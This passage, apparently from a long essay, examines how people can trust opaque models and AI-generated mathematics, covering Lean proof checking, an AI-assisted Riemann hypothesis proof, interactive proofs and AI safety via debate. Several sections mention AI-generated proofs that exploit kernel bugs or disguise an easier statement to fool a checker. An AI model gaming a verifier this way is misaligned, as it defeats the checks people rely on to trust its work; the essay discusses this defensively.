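John Symons and Ramón Alvarado set a stricter standard, under which trust in a simulation also needs support from established theory. AlphaFold's success suggests that this is too strict. Biologists quoted by Buijsman and Durán say it predicts protein shapes so well because the library of known shapes for single protein domains is essentially complete, so a new protein is rarely very different from everything in the training data. AlphaFold did not need to learn the physics of folding. For example, it can accurately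 predict the shape of a haemoglobin chain, even though the chain would never have that shape in nature without the iron-containing molecule it holds. Biologists can reasonably rely on such predictions because of what they know about proteins, even if they know little about the network.

### Weak links between model and world

People may want to understand the world through a model as well as rely on its answers. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to such understanding is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

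Sullivan's first example is a model simple enough to run with coins on a chequerboard. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coin to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin would stay where it was if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

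Anyone can understand this model completely, but it could not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers had evidence that such preferences affect where people move. They found some limited evidence about 20 years later, and the model had not changed in the meantime. The model also explains just as much when someone runs it on a computer whose inner workings they know nothing about as when they run it on a board. Sullivan concludes that people can gain understanding from a model with hidden steps, provided there is good evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to explain.

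Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model supports this view. Doctors could read all of it, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to see that one of its patterns was misleading.

One objection is that opacity makes evidence for the link harder to collect. Buijsman and Durán report an argument by Srećković and colleagues that researchers can't design an experiment to test a pattern unless they can find out which pattern the model uses. The colon cancer research shows that this is too pessimistic, because pathologists could test what the model had found, though only after other researchers had identified the patches of tissue behind its high scores. Opacity and link uncertainty are therefore less separate than Sullivan's argument suggests, because people usually have to reduce opacity before they can reduce link uncertainty.

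### What statistics can't establish

Someone who only wants accurate predictions needs evidence that a model's accuracy on test cases will carry over to new cases. Scorzato argues that test results can't supply this evidence by themselves. Infinitely many models fit any given set of results but make different predictions about the next case.

Suppose two networks classify the same 950 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, one by examining the lungs and the other by recognising the hospital. Their scores and margins of error are equal, but only the first is likely to work at other hospitals. Testing both on more X-rays from the same hospitals would narrow the margins but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

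Scorzato explains this with the traditional distinction between statistical and systematic errors. Statistical errors follow a known pattern of chance, so people can calculate their size, for example with Hoeffding's bound. Systematic errors come from things like a faulty instrument or an unrepresentative sample, and people can estimate them only by making further assumptions. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to systematic errors, because the probabilities that a deep network outputs tend to become more overconfident as its inputs become less familiar.

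The same problem exists in physics, where Newton's laws passed every test for more than two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. Scorzato nevertheless thinks that traditional scientific models deserve more confidence than deep networks. They explain many phenomena with a few assumptions, so scientists test the same assumptions in many fields. They also usually come with measurable conditions for their use, so a user can tell when to stop relying on them. Developers almost never specify such conditions for a deep network, because they don't know which features it uses.

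Scorzato concludes that people must be able to review a model's assumptions before they can plausibly judge its reliability. They don't have to follow every step. Nobody can check the millions of operations in a physics simulation by hand, but a few equations determine them all. In a deep network, nobody knows which details matter, so all the parameters may have to count as assumptions.

The X-ray study strongly supports the claim that statistics aren't enough. The case for readable assumptions is weaker, because a short list of assumptions can still be false. Also, even without understanding the network, people can sometimes make sure that new cases resemble the old ones. Scorzato suggests using networks for tasks where the training data can cover almost every possible input, such as reading printed letters in a few known fonts. He also exempts uses in which people or machines independently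 check each output.

### Thermometers and experts

Few people who take a child's temperature could explain how the thermometer works. Even before he had a theory of heat, Regnault had good reason to prefer air thermometers, because their readings agreed with one another. People can test models in a similar way by training two at different hospitals and comparing their answers. If the models disagree about an X-ray, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both may have learned the same shortcut.

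The comparison fails for cases that nobody has tested. A thermometer responds smoothly to a single quantity, so if it is right at 36 °C and 40 °C, it is almost certainly close at 38 °C. The pneumonia network took in about 50,000 pixels. Buijsman and Durán note that in other image networks, changing a few pixels can turn the answer from "panda" to "gibbon", and Scorzato reports that networks can make such mistakes with more than 99% confidence. Right answers on two similar pictures are therefore much weaker evidence about a third. The thermometer's maker also knows when it will stop working, for instance because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. The parent can rely on the maker's understanding, but nobody understands the network that well.

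Relying on a model may be like believing an expert. Grote and colleagues point out that a doctor who has to weigh a model's answer against their own judgement faces much the same problem as someone deciding whether to believe another person. A patient can reasonably trust a radiologist who can't fully explain how they read scans. In one respect the model is easier to trust, since a hospital can test it on 1,000 cases overnight and then install an exact copy. A radiologist who did well on the same test might do worse the next day because they were tired.

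But patients also rely on what they know about people in general. A radiologist who can recognise pneumonia in New York can almost certainly recognise it in Indiana, so nobody thinks to test this. The same expectation misleads people about networks. Buijsman and Durán describe image models that become highly inaccurate when a familiar object is rotated or appears in an unusual place. Radiologists can also notice that a scan is unlike any they have seen and ask a colleague. They may lose their licences if they are careless.

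A patient who still has doubts can get a second opinion from a radiologist who trained elsewhere. Running another copy of the same model would produce the same answer. A different model might help, but not if it learned from the same X-rays and picked up the same shortcut. The patient would learn more from a model trained on X-rays from other hospitals, or from a doctor who had not seen the first answer.

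## What is gained when a computer checks a proof that no one has read?

Second opinions can make a diagnosis more credible, but they can't prove it. Mathematicians are in a better position because they can ask for a proof. If every step of a proof is valid, its conclusion follows, however unreliable or opaque the model that wrote it. Models can now write proofs that are far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians use another computer program to check the steps.

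### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. Mathematicians use it more than any other such language, as Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). One attraction is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. "Even" means "twice some whole number", so the proof has to supply a whole number and show that doubling it gives a + b:

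1. a = 2j and b = 2k, by assumption.
2. a + b = 2j + 2k, by substitution.
3. 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), by a law of arithmetic that Mathlib already contains, with its own proof.
4. So a + b is twice j + k.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the author had written j + k + 1 in the last line, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the steps.

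Someone who accepts the result trusts that the kernel works correctly and that the formal statement means what they think it means. They also trust the axioms, which are assumed without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which would expose an author who had added the theorem itself as an axiom.

The benefit is easy to see in the 722 mathematics papers written with AI that OpenAI released in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

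### Proofs that no person can survey

Philosophers debated what a computer's check is worth long before Lean existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map needs at most four colours for neighbouring regions to differ. They reduced the problem to a long list of cases and had a computer go through them. Anyone could rerun the program, but there were too many cases for a person to realistically read, as Enayat recounts in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026).

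Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people must be able to recognise and reproduce it, even if it is long or difficult. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof failed this standard, and that accepting it would change what mathematicians mean by a proof. He asked, in effect, whether someone who relies on the computer's output has a proof or only the result of an experiment.

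Appel and Haken understood their strategy and left only the cases to the machine, but in November 2026 a mathematician released a proof whose strategy he did not yet fully understand.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as a sum over all the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

It is also a product with one factor for each prime number:

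ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

For s = 2, the sum is about 1.645, and the first three factors of the product already give 1.56. Because the two formulas agree, facts about the function are also facts about primes. The formulas work only for some values of s, but mathematicians have extended the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form x + iy, where x and y are real numbers and i² = −1. Its real part is x.

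The extended zeta function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann called it very probable that all the others have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. Computing zeros one at a time could never prove Riemann's conjecture, because infinitely many would remain unchecked. A held-out test can't guarantee a model's next answer for the same reason: it covers only some of the possible cases.

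On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to read it all.

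Alpöge acknowledged in the announcement that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He had steered the work towards a promising approach, but Claude had then gone into areas where he had little expertise. He had also generated a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be more or less than 1/2. He decided to release only the Lean code.

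### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days earlier, Xena had set out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all of them:

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
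| Does the code compile, that is, does Lean process all of it without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it successfully |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The third question matters because a dishonest file could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to a much easier statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed as if it might have been written to mislead. The communities therefore used separate tools to compare the statements. They also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which can't execute code hidden in the original files.

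Repeating the check takes a powerful computer but no knowledge of number theory. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provides the exported proof as a 62-gigabyte file that anyone can download. One checker checked its 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. The proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One is that an object can be chosen from any collection that isn't empty.

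### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is a computer program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug that could make the kernel accept any false statement.

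The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it passed because of a second, unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug within an hour of the report. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still give useful protection if people keep them up to date.

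Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. If two checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were independent, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both would accept it. But this calculation doesn't apply when someone searches for a proof that exploits a fault in each checker, and AI has made such searches much easier.

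*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger safeguard. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but wanted a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets everything the checker accepts as statements about sets, and shows that they are all true if set theory is free of contradictions.

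That condition can't be removed entirely. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so a checker's proof always has to assume something further. Mathematicians have tested set theory for a century, which makes it a good assumption.

Some practical risks remain too. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. The software that turns con-leche's code into a working program could also introduce errors. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Breitner dealt with this second risk by producing con-ron, a version in another programming language, and proving that it follows the same procedure.

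Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, and so did checkers that other people had written in several languages. A false proof would have had to exploit a different flaw in each checker, or a flaw in the mathematics they share. This is much better evidence than agreement alone, which was all Regnault had for his air thermometers.

### What the statement says

No checker can tell whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

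for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement covered only odd numbers, for example, Lean would accept a very short proof, because the powers would all be odd and the sum of two odd numbers is even. The proof would be valid, but it would do almost nothing to solve Fermat's problem.

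Lean code can also prove less than a reader might assume. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

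The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long. In words, it is:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statement by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless value at 1, about −0.977.

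The mathematician David Loeffler left out this condition when he first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. The condition turns out to make no difference because the value isn't 0, but an expert had still overlooked the issue in a single line.

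That line also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. People can test a definition by proving results they already know should follow from it, which is similar to how psychologists check construct validity. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) develops these functions far enough to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A faulty definition would probably have made such a proof impossible.

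Other statements are much harder to judge. The Xena blog describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. Confirming that the formal statement is correct would mean checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had done so. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a hasty effort to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage. One reason to share their concern is that Lean can't catch errors in definitions, and later theorems inherit those errors.

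### Making the proof shorter

Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. By the earlier estimate, a person could read those in 13 working days instead of eight years. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels in a standard set of checks accepted the new version. The team also published a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version was evidently not the easiest to follow.

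*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts. It concerns a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to a number y, minus the value one would expect on average:

1. **A bound.** For certain combinations of such counts, the difference never rises much above √y over long stretches of numbers.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part r would make the difference rise and fall in waves whose height grows like y^r. With r = 0.6 and y = 10¹², the waves would reach about 16 million, ignoring constants, while √y is only 1 million. Waves this large would eventually break the bound, so no zero can have a real part above 1/2.
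3. **No zeros to the left.** Apart from the zeros at negative even numbers, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second part has ruled out.

The second and third parts use well-understood mathematics. The bound is the hard part. It relies on theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion of a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum of a million terms.

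### Explanations with a gap in the middle

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof for human readers, in the style of traditional number theory. The second version, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages. According to Rubinstein, the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound like the one above and two estimates that it proves. It reduces the bound to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so it doesn't prove the bound itself. It also identifies what it takes from the Lean code.

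The argument in the guide therefore has this form:

13 hypotheses → bound → Riemann hypothesis

Lean has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but this doesn't show that the 13 hypotheses are true, because a false assumption can lead to a true conclusion. Each hypothesis needs its own proof, or a careful match with something the Lean code proves.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a shorter route. It samples a weighted sum over inert primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Inert primes are those that remain prime in a larger number system. For example, if we allow numbers such as 2 + i, then 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3 still is. Holtz shows that sampling so sparsely loses no information about any zero to the right of 1/2, but states in the abstract that the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound the argument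 needs.

By early December, people could follow how the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither account yet included a complete proof of the bound written for human readers. Most of the new ideas were in the part still unexplained.

Even a complete written account could differ from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, the translation may prove the theorem in a different way. The paper found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, since it does not depend on the written version, but someone who studied the written version could be learning an argument that nobody had checked.

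### Quick to verify, hard to find

Some results are easy to check without Lean. In July 2026, mathematicians learned that AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns transformations built from polynomials. Here is a simple one:

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The transformation (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches areas near each point, of 1 everywhere. Another polynomial transformation, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial transformation can be undone by another one whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a polynomial transformation that has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, and so can't be undone.

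Anyone with a computer algebra program can check both properties by multiplying out the formulas. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. As with the factors of 8,051, checking the answer doesn't show how anyone could have found it. So even a result short enough to read in full can leave people without an explanation, although it is much easier to study than 17 million lines.

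### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In their view, a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that people have a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. They grant that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but point out that other mathematicians can find these because they understand the argument.

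A 2023 paper, also by Eamon Duede, defended opaque models as a source of hypotheses, provided that scientists can test these independently. Lean provides such a test, so it doesn't matter for the truth of the theorem that nobody can see how Claude found the proof. The new objection is that the proof itself, which is the evidence for the theorem, is opaque.

Many mathematicians see a formal proof as the ideal that ordinary proofs only approximate, because it makes every inference explicit. By this standard, the Lean code is a full proof whether or not anyone has read it. By contrast, Klowden and Tao (2026) report in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that referees don't always check long papers line by line, and often rely on a "smell", an experienced reader's sense of whether an argument is sound. They add that a clear strategy makes an argument more robust, because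 a reader who understands the strategy can often repair a local mistake.

In a 1999 essay that Enayat discusses, Yehuda Rav gave the strongest reason for wanting more than a certificate. He held that proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, and that these are more valuable than the theorem. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that mathematicians could use to find out whether any statement was true. Its users would learn many facts from it but no methods.

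De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean proof didn't give people this kind of knowledge when it appeared. But "empty" seems too strong. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and they can now drop the "if". Verification has also made the proof easier to study. Sernau's team could cut more than 99% of the code and find out within hours whether they had broken anything. Readers can also check parts separately. According to the illustrated guide, Lean has confirmed the step from the bound to the hypothesis, with the bound as an explicit assumption.

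### From generation to canonicalization

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay written three months before the Riemann proof, warned that people might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. The essay divides work on a problem into five stages. They fit the Riemann proof well:

| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
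|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding a proof | Complete |
| Verification | Establishing that it is correct | Complete within about a day |
| Exposition | Explaining it clearly | Guides exist, but the bound lacks a full human proof |
| Digestion and acceptance | Other mathematicians absorb it and use it | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | It enters textbooks in its most natural form | Not yet begun |

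Tao thinks AI speeds up the early stages more than the later ones, so proofs will pile up in between. The number of solved problems used to be a reasonable measure of progress because solving one usually also produced methods, textbooks and trained students. Under Goodhart's law, it becomes a worse measure once companies compete to raise it.

Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. In this stage, mathematicians restate a theorem in its natural generality, connect it to related results and replace its first proof with a better one. AI depends on this work too, since models train on the theories it produced.

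Better writing by AI won't necessarily solve the problem of exposition. Tao observes that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries through the new ideas. Alpöge's prose version, with its opening remark about numbers that aren't 1/2, is an extreme example. But a proof can also be so polished that every step looks equally easy, which makes it hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read. When people write up something they found difficult, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma. Tao calls these signs "natural friction". They show readers where to slow down, and they pass on some of the tacit knowledge that Polanyi thought no teacher could put into words.

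Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes as a young man. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. This is only one talented reader's experience, but researchers could test the idea in an experiment by giving students polished and unpolished versions of the same proof, then asking them to prove a related theorem.

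Tao also proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By this rule, Alpöge should have waited. The rule would discourage people from releasing hundreds of proofs and leaving others to make sense of them. In this case, though, waiting would have delayed Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz, who could begin only once the code was public. It might be better to let people publish such proofs but give them full credit only when someone can explain the result.

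Mathematicians are trying to learn this proof. On December 1, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Attending a lecture doesn't show that anyone understood the proof. Using its method on a new problem would be a better test. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions than the Lean proof covers. If mathematicians could work out for themselves which parts of the argument carry over to those functions and which need changing, they would have learned more than that the theorem is true.

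## Can a checker verify what it could not have worked out?

Lean's kernel could check the Riemann proof only by processing every step. Other claims take much less work to check than to establish, because a checker who asks random questions can expose a false answer without repeating the calculation behind it. Such a checker may even be unable to work out the answer itself. The strongest guarantees apply to questions with a precise definition of a correct answer. For other questions, researchers have been testing whether people can judge answers well when two AI models argue in front of them.

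### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a computer pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. If both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an untrusted computer reports that AB = C for these small matrices, where semicolons separate the rows:

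A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last number should be 50. Freivalds' test can detect the mistake without computing AB. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to get a list r of 0s and 1s, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so C must be wrong. If r is (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), and the checker misses the mistake.

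A correct product always passes. A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, pick a wrong entry in C and hold every coin toss fixed except the one for its column. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. If the checker repeats the test 20 times with new tosses, a wrong product passes every round with probability at most:

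(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

For the large matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of the ordinary method.

Hoeffding's guarantee for a held-out test requires the test cases to be a random sample of future cases. In Freivalds' test, the randomness comes from the checker's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds for all matrices, even if someone placed the error to deceive the checker. The checker only has to keep the tosses secret until C is fixed. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C, because the test would check only the first.

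### Questioning an untrusted prover

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may lie. An interactive proof must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

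Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colours is right every time. If the balls were the same, the friend would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The man can therefore verify a difference he can't see, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

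The same approach works for calculations. The sum-check protocol, from 1990, verifies the total of a formula over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take this formula:

g(x, y) = xy + x + 2y

The four combinations give 0, 2, 1 and 4, so the total is 7. Suppose a dishonest prover claims 8. The verifier asks for the total with x left open, which is really g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 3x + 2. The values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total, so the prover has to send something else, such as 4x + 2. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's expression gives 42, but g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 32, so the verifier rejects the claim. The verifier would have missed the lie only by picking x = 0, the one value at which the two expressions agree.

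With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations, far too many for the verifier to add up. The protocol needs only 50 rounds, one for each variable, and the verifier evaluates g only once, at the end. If no variable is squared and the verifier picks from a billion values, the probability that it accepts a false total is at most 50 in a billion.

Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. A verifier can do still more with two provers who can't communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the idea as checking the provers against each other, like suspects trying to cover up a crime. These results are general, but they require a precisely stated problem, and the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing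 power.

### Is the model nearly the best available?

A held-out test can show that a model is wrong in 15% of cases, but not whether that is good. A customer who has paid a company to train a model may want to know if a much better one was possible. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call their approach to this problem PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The company has to convince the customer that:

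error of the model ≤ lowest error of any model of the same kind + ε

Here ε is a small margin. The customer can easily estimate the left side with a held-out test. The right side is harder to estimate because it concerns every possible model of that kind, and finding the best one would mean repeating the company's work.

The company can help by giving the customer evidence that no model does well. Suppose each model predicts illness when a blood test reading is at or above some cut-off. The company reports that 15% of people are ill and have a reading below 40, and that another 15% are healthy and have a reading above 60. A cut-off of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cut-off wrongly flags everyone in the second, so every cut-off is wrong for at least 15% of people. The customer can check the two percentages on a modest random sample without searching for the best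 cut-off.

This evidence can understate the lowest possible error by up to half, so the guarantee for models of this type is looser: the error is at most twice the lowest possible error plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to models made up of d separate cut-offs. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d for learning such a model and to √d for verifying it. If d is 10,000, verification takes about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

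Another of their protocols covers a broad class of models that includes decision trees. To learn one, the prover needs to choose cases and ask for their labels, but the verifier has only random examples. The verifier sends the prover a list of cases to look up, including some whose labels the verifier can already work out, without revealing which ones they are. If the prover lies too often, the verifier will probably catch it on one of these.

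If the verifier follows the protocol, it is unlikely to accept a poor model, however powerful the prover is. But, as in a held-out test, the verifier's own labelled examples must be a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of models for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds general tools and more protocols, but for classes of yes-or-no functions that are far simpler than a language model.

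### Models that prove their own answers

Even a model with the lowest possible error is sometimes wrong. A student who gets the answer 42 from a model that is right 90% of the time still doesn't know whether 42 is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to supply a proof with each answer. A simple program written by people then checks the proof.

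They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3:

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The program confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the equation's left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The same reasoning shows that no wrong answer can have a proof of this kind.

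The researchers trained a small transformer on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They started with examples of valid proofs. They then either let the model write its own proofs and learn from those the program accepted, or trained it on examples that included intermediate steps:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
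| Valid proofs, then its own accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The program rejects every wrong answer from any model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training, which only affects how often a model can prove its right answers. A missing proof is weak evidence of a mistake, because the model in the second row failed to prove 39.7% of its answers and only about 3% of those were wrong.

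Someone has to write a checking program for each task and show that it never accepts a wrong answer. In these experiments, each task also needed its own model. Since then, it has become common to train language models, including those that write proofs in Lean, on whether a checker accepts their answers. This training works only where a program can check whether an answer is right, and nobody can write such a program for questions like whether a new treatment policy is wise.

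### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue for different answers to such a question and a person decide which one won. Training would reward the winner. As with the diamond in the vault, the person would be judging something they can't fully inspect, but each model would be looking for anything the person had missed in the other's argument. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

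A simple case shows how a debate could help a weak judge. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks the model with the false total for the total of each half of the list. At least one of these must also be false, and the opponent points to it. They then split that half and continue. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up in the list.

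Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle every problem that Shamir's theorem covers. Their only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits. In the original theory, the honest side might need an astronomical number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced debates that the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

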